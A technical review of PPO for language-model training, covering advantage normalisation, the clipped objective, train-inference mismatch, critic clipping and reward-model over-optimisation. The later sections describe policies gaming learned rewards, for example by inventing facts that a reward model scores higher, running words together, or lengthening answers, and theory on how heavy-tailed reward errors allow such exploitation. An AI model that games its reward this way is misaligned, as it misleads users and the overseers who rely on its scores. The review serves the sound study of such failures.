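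Other experiments with automatic rewards mostly found that the choice matters little. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, found no significant difference in test performance or growth in response length between normalising by minibatch, by group and not at all. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports similarly small differences for a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, though after only 80 steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, concludes that details such as normalisation mainly affect how efficiently training uses computation and hardly change the performance it eventually reaches.

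Two studies found larger effects. *SeeUPO* (2026) trained tool-using agents with three versions of the advantage, all of which subtracted a group mean. The average score was 47.1 without further normalisation, 60.3 with normalisation by group and 60.8 with normalisation by batch. Rescaling therefore helped considerably, but it hardly mattered whether the standard deviation came from the group or the batch. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) found that centring within each group worked best. Whitening over the whole batch, as in plain REINFORCE++, did badly because differences in difficulty between search queries dominated the advantages. PPO's critic should prevent this problem to the extent that it predicts how difficult each prompt is.

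Normalisation can also determine which of several rewards the policy learns from. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. With GRPO, the model produced the correct format 76% of the time. Removing the division by the standard deviation reduced this to 0%, while average accuracy barely changed, from 30.2% to 29.3%. Normalising each reward separately before combining them gave 81% for format and 32.8% for accuracy.

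## The clipped objective and the size of each update

PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch, but only the first starts from the policy that generated the responses. The clipped objective limits how much the policy can gain by changing during the later steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a simpler alternative to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which puts a hard limit on the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one.

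### The probability ratio

For a sampled token yₜ, the probability ratio compares the current policy π with the policy μ that sampled the response:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / μ(yₜ | sₜ).

Without clipping, PPO would maximise the average of ρₜ Âₜ over the batch. The ratio corrects for the age of the sample. If the current policy is twice as likely to choose a token as the sampling policy was, the token counts twice. Because ∇ρ = ρ ∇log π, the gradient for one token is

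ρₜ Âₜ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ),

which is the ordinary policy gradient when the ratio is 1.

This correction accounts for the change in how each token is chosen, but not for the change in the probability of reaching that point in the text. The advantages are also still estimated for the old policy. The objective is therefore reliable only while the two policies are similar, but maximising it would keep raising the ratio of every token with a positive advantage.

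Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive how large the error can become for text. They measure change by the total variation divergence, which is the total probability that moves from some tokens to others. If D is the largest such divergence at any position, T the number of tokens and ξ the largest absolute reward, the true improvement falls short of the predicted one by at most

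2 ξ T (T − 1) D².

For a 53-token summary and a divergence of 0.1, this is 55 ξ, although no policy can improve by more than 2 ξ. A second bound, based on the average divergence, still gives 21 ξ. The theory therefore explains why small updates are safer, but its bounds are too loose to determine how small they should be.

### The clipped objective case by case

For each token, Schulman and colleagues take the smaller of two terms:

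min( ρₜ Âₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Âₜ ).

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Makes the token more likely |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Makes the token more likely |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
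| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | Makes the token less likely |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Makes the token less likely |

The gradient is zero once the policy has moved far enough in the direction given by the sign of the advantage. The objective stays at 1.2 in the third row however much the ratio rises, and at −0.8 in the fourth however much the ratio falls.

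In the first and last rows, the ratio has left the range in the wrong direction, perhaps because an update for some other token moved it. The clipped term alone would have no gradient there, so the policy could not correct the mistake, but taking the minimum keeps the gradient. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the same rule as a mask, under which a token contributes if Âₜ(ρₜ − 1) ≤ 0 or |ρₜ − 1| ≤ ε.

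Clipping does not limit the update for a token that has a negative advantage and a ratio above the clipping range. If the ratio has risen to 10, the token's gradient has ten times the weight it would have at a ratio of 1.

Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping scored 0.76 with ε = 0.1, 0.82 with 0.2 and 0.70 with 0.3. Without any limit the score was −0.39, mainly because one task ended far below the random policy. The best penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy scored 0.74. These results are strong evidence for limiting the updates in some way, and weaker evidence for clipping over a penalty. As with λ, they may not carry over to language models.

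### A limit per batch, not per run

Clipping does not bound the ratio. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) says the method aims to remove the incentive for pushing the policy away from the old one. A single step can move a ratio from 1 to 1.5 because clipping is applied to the ratio before the step, not after it. Later steps can move it further because tokens share parameters, so an update for one token changes the probabilities of others. Once the ratio is outside the clipping range on the side favoured by the advantage, the token's own gradient is zero and does not bring the ratio back.

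Clipping limits change within a batch but not over the whole run, because each new batch resets every ratio to 1. Suppose a token starts with a probability of 0.001 and becomes 1.2 times as likely in every batch. The ratio never exceeds the limit, yet after 37 batches the probability is 0.85. The KL penalty limits this drift because it compares the policy with the fixed reference model. The token's log-ratio is now 6.7, so at β = 0.05 the penalty subtracts 0.34 points from the reward.

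In PPO experiments with a learned reward model, Zheng and colleagues fixed the sampling distribution to that of the reference model so that the comparison never reset. They describe this as equivalent to keeping an infinitely large store of old responses. They expected severe damage but saw only fluctuations late in training. Combined with the KL penalty, the change made training even more stable but led to a worse final policy.

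Both effects make sense if the ratio then compares the policy with the reference model. The clipped objective stops raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once the token is 1.2 times as likely as it was after supervised fine-tuning. Clipping then limits drift over the whole run, as the KL penalty does, but it applies the same limit to every token, however much a larger change would improve the score.

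### Reusing a batch

At the first gradient step on a new batch, the current policy and the sampling policy are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Clipping can affect the update only on later steps, or when an older version of the policy generated the responses.

Huang and colleagues take four steps on each full batch, so clipping can act in three of them. Clipping can also act when each response is used only once. InstructGPT made one pass over each batch but split it into eight parts, so the policy had changed by the second part and the ratios there could differ from 1.

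In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) tested how far each batch can be reused. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, using GRPO's clipped objective and no KL penalty. Training became unstable at about 8 passes over each batch and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. Splitting each batch into up to eight parts did not cause a collapse by itself, but could when combined with four passes. Clipping therefore allows moderate reuse but does not make repeated passes safe in general.

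### The ratio as a measure of change

A ratio measures relative change, which can differ greatly from the absolute change in probability. The table applies ε = 0.2 to four changes, assuming that the sign of the advantage matches the direction of each change. The last two are examples from Qi and colleagues.

| Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Outside the range? | Probability moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
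| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.10 | No | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.0013 | 1.30 | Yes | 0.0003 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | Yes | 0.0099 |
| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.81 | No | 0.19 |

The first change moves 300 times as much probability as the second, but only the second exceeds the limit. A token whose probability starts above 0.83 can never exceed the upper limit, because its probability cannot rise above 1. *BandPO* (2026) calls the upper limit vacuous for such tokens and points out that the permitted increase shrinks towards zero for rare tokens.

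Rare tokens also reach the limit more easily. If an update raises a token's log-odds by 0.2, a token with probability 0.001 gets a ratio of 1.22, which is outside the clipping range, while one with probability 0.90 rises only to 0.917, a ratio of 1.02. Qi and colleagues found that most clipped tokens in a reasoning run had probabilities below about 0.15. *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization for Efficient LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) likewise found that clipping mainly affects low-probability tokens, including ones with positive advantages. According to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), such tokens are often exploratory, so clipping them can slow the discovery of better responses.

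Averaged over tokens sampled from the old policy, |ρ − 1| is exactly twice the total variation divergence. PPO, however, uses the ratio of a single sampled token, which can be a poor estimate of that average. Suppose one token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 and all the others rise in proportion, from 0.01 to 0.20 in total. The divergence is 0.19, but the sampled ratio is 0.81, within the clipping range, in 99% of samples and 20 in the other 1%.

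### Wider ranges and limits on divergence

Clip-Higher, a technique from the reasoning method DAPO, raises only the upper limit so that rare tokens with positive advantages can gain more probability in each batch. It typically limits the probability ratio to between 0.8 and 1.28. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 before its gradient vanishes, instead of 0.012. The gain is small in absolute terms because, as *BandPO* points out, the permitted change is still proportional to the old probability.

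Qi and colleagues tested the upper and lower clipping limits by removing one or both for tokens with probabilities below 0.1. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and verifiable rewards. Removing the upper limit kept the policy's choices varied but hardly sped up learning. Removing the lower limit made early learning much faster, but the policy's choices later became less varied and its reward fell. Removing both gave fast and stable learning, which suggests that Clip-Higher addresses only half of the problem by raising only the upper limit.

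Their own method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), replaces the test on the ratio with a test on the divergence. A simple version uses only the change in the sampled token's probability:

|π(yₜ | sₜ) − μ(yₜ | sₜ)| ≤ δ.

Like PPO, DPPO drops a token's gradient only if the policy has already moved too far in the favoured direction. With δ = 0.1, a rise in a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0013 would be within the limit, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.80 would exceed it. The simple test misses shifts in probability among tokens that the policy did not sample. A version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens detects more of these shifts, but it performed about the same.

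In five larger experiments on mathematics with verifiable rewards, DPPO learned faster and more stably than GRPO with Clip-Higher. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* criticises DPPO for applying the same threshold at every position. An early token can affect every token after it, so the same change in probability may matter more early in a response than late.

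*Simple Policy Optimization* keeps the ratio but replaces the clip with a quadratic penalty:

ρₜ Âₜ − |Âₜ| (ρₜ − 1)² / (2ε).

For an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, the slope of this objective with respect to the ratio falls from 1 at a ratio of 1 to 0.5 at 1.1, zero at 1.2 and −0.5 at 1.3. Unlike clipping, the penalty pulls the ratio back once it passes the limit. The penalty also weakens updates inside the range, and because it still uses the ratio, it restrains rare tokens as much as clipping does. Çağatan and colleagues adapted this objective to language models as clipping-free policy optimisation (CFPO).

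### Clipping with learned reward models

Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's clip affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average when they trained Pythia and Llama models of about 7 billion parameters on human preferences for Reddit summaries and dialogue. Turning off clipping for both the policy and the critic made no meaningful difference to the training reward. Also removing the probability ratio, with λ = 1, improved the reward slightly. They conclude that the policy changes so slowly in this setting that large off-policy updates are rare.

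That simplified version also beat full PPO when GPT-4 judged the final responses. Its win rate was 70.4% on summaries, compared with 67.6% for full PPO, and 52.3% on dialogue with Llama, compared with 32.0%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping, because setting λ = 1 improved training in the same study.

Limiting updates can be necessary even when the clipping rate is low, since a few updates can destabilise training. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. Without any limit, training collapsed even at a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶. It became stable when they blocked only the updates for tokens that had negative advantages and whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of updates. With a threshold of 0.8, training still collapsed.

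This experiment used verifiable rewards and long reasoning, so it does not contradict Ahmadian and colleagues' result for short responses. But it means that a clipping rate of 5%, or even 1%, is weak evidence of what would happen without the clip.

Çağatan and colleagues compared clipping with CFPO on Llama 3 8B, using a learned reward model. Both versions used RLOO, a critic-free method that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. Under clipping, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off, while the responses grew longer and the clipping rate increased. With CFPO, the reward rose more steadily and response length stayed stable.

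| Test | SFT model | Clipping | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate (%) | 3.5 | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (%) | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 6.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 |
| IFEval, exact instructions (%) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests (%) | 60.3 | 53.1 | 57.7 |

CFPO did only slightly worse on the preference tests and preserved more of the model's other abilities. The pattern was the same without a KL penalty, where the average on the six tests was 57.2% for CFPO and 50.5% for clipping. But the researchers used the same settings for both objectives, and CFPO weakens every update that moves the ratio in the favoured direction, not just those outside the range. A lower learning rate or an earlier stop might have given the clipped version some of the same benefit.

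Qi and colleagues also tried DPPO with a learned reward model, on Gemma-2-9B-It and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It raised the reward faster than GRPO and to a higher final level. A higher learned reward could reflect over-optimisation, but the Qwen policy also did well on AlpacaEval 2. It won 79.9% of comparisons before correction for length and 80.9% after, so longer responses do not explain its success on that test. Neither of these comparisons used a critic, so they provide little evidence about how a different limit would interact with critic errors in full PPO.

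### Dropout and numerical mismatch

The ratio should be 1 before the policy changes, but this requires both calculations of a token's probability to give the same result. Dropout can make the results differ, which is partly why Huang and colleagues disable it. If dropout raised a token's log-probability by 0.2 in the second calculation, the ratio would be 1.22, and PPO might discard the token's gradient even though no training had taken place.

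A less obvious mismatch arises because modern systems generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as Megatron-LM (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026). The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, because they round numbers and order calculations differently. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that in a GRPO run with Qwen3-1.7B, the difference in probability was small on average but reached 1.0, the largest possible value, for extreme tokens.

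Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of training from that of the software:

π_train,new / π_sample,old = (π_train,new / π_train,old) · (π_train,old / π_sample,old).

The first factor on the right is the update ratio, which starts at 1. The second is the mismatch ratio k, which may not be 1 even before the first update. If p is the training program's probability for the token and d is the difference between the two programs' log-odds, then

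k = p + (1 − p) eᵈ.

With d = 0.5, k is 1.006 for a token with probability 0.99 but 1.64 for a token with probability 0.01, so rare tokens are more sensitive to numerical errors as well as to updates. The mismatch is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some parts of the network for each token, because a tiny rounding difference can make the two programs activate different parts.

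Multiplying each token's gradient by k corrects the probability of that token, but a few huge values can dominate the batch. Yu and colleagues measured one mixture-of-experts model in which eᵈ averaged 7 and its square averaged 9.2 million. Correcting for the whole response is harder because it requires the product of all the token ratios. Over 500 tokens, a ratio of 1.01 per token gives a product of about 145.

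Researchers disagree about the best remedy. Yu and colleagues cap k at a value that is closer to 1 for high-probability tokens. Their method had the highest average score across five mathematics tests on each of three mixture-of-experts models. In Qi and colleagues' tests, however, capping the ratio at a fixed value made training collapse sooner, possibly because it weakened the gradients of rare tokens.

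Qi and colleagues instead recommend measuring each update against the probabilities that the sampling program actually used. Many open training programs recompute the old probabilities with the training program and clip relative to those. This makes the ratio exactly 1 at the first step, but clipping then doesn't account for the mismatch between the two programs' probabilities. When Qi and colleagues added recomputation to their stable method, the mismatch grew and training collapsed. Skipping recomputation also saves about a quarter of the training computation. Other remedies reduce the mismatch itself by using a more precise number format or by making both programs activate the same parts of a mixture-of-experts model.

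The evidence on these corrections comes from training with verifiable rewards. But the mismatch arises before any reward is used, so it also occurs when training with a learned reward model on the same software.

### Limits on the critic and the optimiser

Many PPO programs also clip the critic's loss. If V_old is the prediction at the start of the batch and G is its target, the clipped prediction and the loss are

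V_clip = V_old + clip(V − V_old, −0.2, 0.2),
loss = max( (V − G)², (V_clip − G)² ).

Suppose the old prediction is 0.5 and the target is 1. Once the new prediction passes 0.7, the clipped term gives the larger error. That term does not change with the new prediction, so the gradient is zero and the loss does not push the critic any further until the next batch.

This limit can slow a critic that starts far from the right values. If the critic predicts −5 where the target is 0.65 and moves by about 0.2 per batch, it needs about 28 batches to reach the target. Unlike the limit on the policy's ratio, this limit also depends on the scale of the rewards. A change of 0.2 is a fifth of the range if rewards lie between 0 and 1, but a fiftieth if they lie between −5 and 5.

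Huang and colleagues clip the critic's predictions at 0.2, and Zheng and colleagues include critic-loss clipping in PPO-max. Ahmadian and colleagues saw no meaningful change when they turned off critic and policy clipping together, so their result does not show the effect of either alone. When the critic starts from a reward model's outputs, there is a good case for leaving its loss unclipped until its predictions reach the right level.

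Gradient clipping, which PPO-max also uses, limits the norm of the gradient. This protects training from a single extreme batch, but it does not control the probability ratio, since a small change in parameters can greatly change some probabilities. If a program adds the policy's and the critic's losses together and clips the combined gradient, a large critic error early in training also shrinks the policy's update. Clipping the two gradients separately avoids this.

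The policy's learning rate affects how often clipping acts, because it determines how far the ratios move in each step. Zheng and colleagues train the critic at three times the policy's rate. The usual reason for a faster critic is that it has to keep up with a changing policy, and a policy that changes too fast makes both the advantages and the critic's targets outdated. Huang and colleagues use one rate for both, six times Zheng and colleagues' policy rate, and their good results on summaries show that PPO can work without separate rates.

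Huang and colleagues multiply the critic's loss by 0.1. When the critic is a separate network, Adam largely cancels this factor because it adjusts for the gradient's size, so a smaller loss weight is not equivalent to a lower learning rate.

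## Stable training and the quality of the resulting model

A PPO run is stable if its losses and gradients stay within bounds and the policy does not degenerate. It succeeds at optimising its objective if the reward rises. The purpose of the training is to produce responses that people prefer, and neither stability nor a rising reward guarantees this. Most tests of clipping, whitening and critic warm-up measure stability or the reward model's score, and far fewer measure what people think of the final model.

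### Good training curves and bad responses

Zheng and colleagues saw pattern collapse when they used unmodified PPO. The loss and the score looked healthy even though the responses had not improved, but the distribution of the scores gradually drifted from its original shape and developed a long tail of unusually high values.

The reward models' mistakes suggest where such scores come from. One test prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish. People preferred the response that asked for more information. The other response wrongly described kleicha as a porridge and pointed to an article, but the English reward model scored it higher. The Chinese reward model similarly favoured a longer answer with invented facts to a question about a gymnast. A policy trained on such scores can increase its reward by sounding helpful while making things up, and the loss would not reveal this.

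Huang and colleagues report a more extreme case from their Reddit summaries. Two of their four 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.25 points from their rewards, but the scores had risen so much that the total reward, which PPO maximises, was still higher. Yet GPT-3.5 preferred these policies' summaries to the human-written references less than 20% of the time. The policies had started to leave out the spaces between words, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

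Much of the problem came from the reward model, which at this size disagreed with GPT-3.5 more than half the time. With the same PPO settings and a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and reward model, the best run won nearly 80% of its comparisons. So settings that work well with one reward model can lead to over-optimisation with a weaker one.

### Warning signs

Zheng and colleagues recommend monitoring response length, perplexity and the KL divergence from the SFT model. All three changed markedly when the reward model's score stopped agreeing with human judgement, but each can also change for harmless reasons.

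| Measurement | Change in a collapsing run | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Rises | Fuller answers can be better |
| Perplexity | Falls | The policy becomes surer of good answers |
| KL divergence | Rises | Any learning moves the policy |
| Distribution of scores | Develops a long tail | Some responses really are much better |

The divergence is summed over tokens, so it is hard to interpret without the response length. Huang and colleagues' summaries have at most 53 tokens, so 50 nats corresponds to an average log-ratio of at least 0.94 per token. The policy typically gave each token it sampled about 2.6 times the probability the SFT model gave it. At 85 nats, the factor is about 5. In a response of 1,000 tokens, 50 nats would be only 0.05 per token, or a factor of 1.05.

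Length and divergence take almost no compute to measure, so they are a good way to decide when to run a judged comparison. They cannot replace one, because the level at which quality starts to fall depends on the reward model.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a proxy's score, and used the gold score to check whether the responses had improved.

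The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score under PPO closely follows

R(d) = d · (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. For illustration, take a = 1 and b = 0.4.

| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.79 | 1.54 | 0.79 | −0.03 |

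Setting the slope to zero gives the peak at log d = a/b − 1, which here corresponds to a divergence of about 20 nats. Under this formula, the whole gain has disappeared once the divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. The curve is flat near the peak, so stopping somewhat early or late loses little of the gain.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly depended on their size. If b falls from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example, the peak moves from 20 to 106 nats and the best gain rises from 1.79 to 3.09. At 1 nat, log d is zero, so b has no effect. A better reward model therefore helps mainly when the policy moves far from its starting point, though Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to that point.

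More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, but making four passes over the same ones was no better than making one. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

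Gao and colleagues compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. PPO needed far more divergence from the initial policy to reach the same improvement or the same amount of over-optimisation. The two methods looked much more alike when their results were plotted against the proxy score instead of divergence. A divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

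### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. When selection raises the proxy score by some amount, true quality rises on average by the fraction

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

With equal variances, a rise of 4 points in the proxy score brings only 2 points of real improvement, but more optimisation never makes the policy worse.

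Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn to reward length in general, even in answers far longer than any it was trained on. They observed this in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, where policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

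Gao and colleagues use a reward model as their gold standard, which probably makes the curves look cleaner than they would with human judges. The gold labels contain no noise, and the gold and proxy models may share some mistakes, which would not show up in the gold score. The researchers also point out that human labels can differ from what people want, which is another source of over-optimisation that their experiments leave out.

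### What the KL penalty does to the curve

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its coefficient, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, although a penalised policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalised one at the same divergence. The penalty just made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending the run early. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to their settings.

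The result fits Zheng and colleagues' experience better than it first appears to. They found the penalty essential in long runs, as it would be if it stops the policy short of the peak and nobody ends the run in time. The result also fits Ackermann and colleagues' success with resetting the reference model. Changing β moves the endpoint along one curve, but the resets seem to have moved the policy to a better curve.

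Finding the peak for early stopping or the right β for a penalty requires judged comparisons at some point. PPO's clip also slows the growth of the divergence, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty did, though they do not know why.

Collecting fresh comparisons during training could raise the curve. Suppose researchers split a run into k rounds that each cover an equal share of the distance d, and train a new reward model before each round. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the formula predicts an additional gain of b · d · log k over a single round. In the example, one round to d = 10 gains 0.79 points, while four rounds of 2.5 would gain 6.3. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction and expect it to fail when the rounds become too short, but it is one reason why Ziegler and colleagues' live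 labelling and Anthropic's weekly updates could have been worth the effort.

### Errors that the penalty cannot contain

The usual argument for the KL penalty is that the reward model was trained mostly on comparisons of text like the SFT model's, so its scores should be reliable for a policy that stays close to the SFT model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that closeness in KL divergence is not enough to ensure this if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail.

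A response's score is its true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if extreme values are so common that P(error > t) · eᶜᵗ grows without limit as t increases, for every positive c. Suppose a policy copies the reference model almost all the time, but with probability 1/t writes a response whose error exceeds t. Its average score rises by about 1 point or more, however large t is. The table compares the policy's KL divergence from the reference model when P(error > t) is 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, and when it is e⁻ᵗ, which is not.

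| Error above | Share of such responses | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain in score remains. At β = 0.05, the policy in the last row gains at least 1 point and incurs a penalty of only 0.0006. Its responses are no better than before, since 99.9% of them come from the reference model and the rest get their scores from reward model error. With the exponential tail, the divergence approaches 1 nat, and with a normal distribution it would grow with t.

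Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then the quality of the optimal policy rises without limit as the penalty weakens.

The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but not that PPO would find one. PPO can only reinforce responses that it samples, and in the last row the reference model writes a suitable response once in a billion attempts. A run of a million rollouts would probably never sample one unless a series of smaller errors led the policy towards it.

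To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues tested Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found only ones that Llama 7B-chat would be very unlikely to write. A policy that wrote the best of them 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama 7B-chat and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and the tails of the scores are only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors.

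If errors are light-tailed, Gao and colleagues' declining curves need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, and give an example in which this alone is enough. In the example, quality has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, and the score is exact for all others. A score above 6 then requires either true quality above 6, which has a chance of one in a billion, or a middling response with a large positive error, which has a chance of about one in 740 at quality 0. Nearly all the highest-scoring responses are therefore middling. Extreme selection on the score does not improve quality, even though the score is unbiased at every level of quality and has no heavy tail.

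In that case, the penalty helps only by limiting how strongly training optimises the policy for high scores, which is consistent with the early-stopping result. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked so well.

### How far the comparisons can take a policy

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the safe divergence depends on the number of comparisons, M, behind the reward model. They treat responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ, and show that no method can improve average quality by more than

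σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where K is the KL divergence from the reference model and p is the chance that a response from the data is a suitable answer to a new prompt. The first limit comes from the distance alone. The second exists because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and a policy has no information about the others. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving further cannot help and may lead to over-optimisation.

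Because the useful divergence grows logarithmically with the number of comparisons, large increases in data bring small improvements. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful divergence from about 7 to 13 nats and the largest possible gain by only 37%.

The experiments followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M fitted almost equally well, at 99.0%, so the form remains uncertain for that model, though √log M did better in tests on the larger proxies. The best gold score still grew slowly with M when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

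Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted up to 8,192 responses per prompt and did not train any policies. Best-of-n selection from that many responses reaches a KL divergence of only 8 nats. PPO uses far more divergence for the same gain, so log(pM) is not a suitable target for a PPO run. With PPO, too, a reward model trained on few comparisons probably supports less optimisation, and doubling the number of comparisons probably extends the limit only a little.

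### How much of the gain is length

A policy can appear to improve just by writing longer responses, because length can raise both the reward model's score and a judge's opinion. Zheng and colleagues saw response length and perplexity change in the same way early in training under every constraint they tried, which they take as a possible sign of bias in the reward model.

One remedy is to compare responses of similar length. Huang and colleagues grouped summaries by their length relative to the human-written reference. PPO's summaries were longer overall than the SFT model's, but they also won more often at every relative length, so length alone does not explain PPO's improvement on this task. A plain win rate may still overstate the improvement, because GPT-3.5 tended to choose longer summaries. This effect varies widely between studies. Correcting for length made little difference to Stiennon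 and colleagues' PPO models but cut the win rate of Çağatan and colleagues' clipped run by more than half.

Correcting for length does not remove over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined DPO and related methods, which use no separate reward model, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also described how win rates judged by GPT-4 changed with divergence. A length correction in the training objective changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A policy that can no longer gain from length can presumably exploit other errors. Smaller models, and models with a smaller divergence budget, relied more on simple features such as length.

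### PPO settings that improve the final model

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, successively added three changes to a basic version of PPO. They whitened the advantages, increased the batch size above the original 64 responses, and slowly updated the reference model as a moving average of the policy's weights. For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B with a learned reward model and measured quality with a different one. For programming, they trained CodeLlama 34B with a verifiable reward, which on the APPS problems was 10 if a program passed all tests and 0 otherwise.

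| Version | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage whitening | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The APPS columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts, and the last column gives the share solved within 1,000. In programming, basic PPO made the SFT model worse on all three measures, but PPO with the changes improved it substantially. In dialogue, basic PPO already achieved 94% of the total gain. Xu and colleagues added the changes cumulatively, so the table does not show the effect of each one alone.

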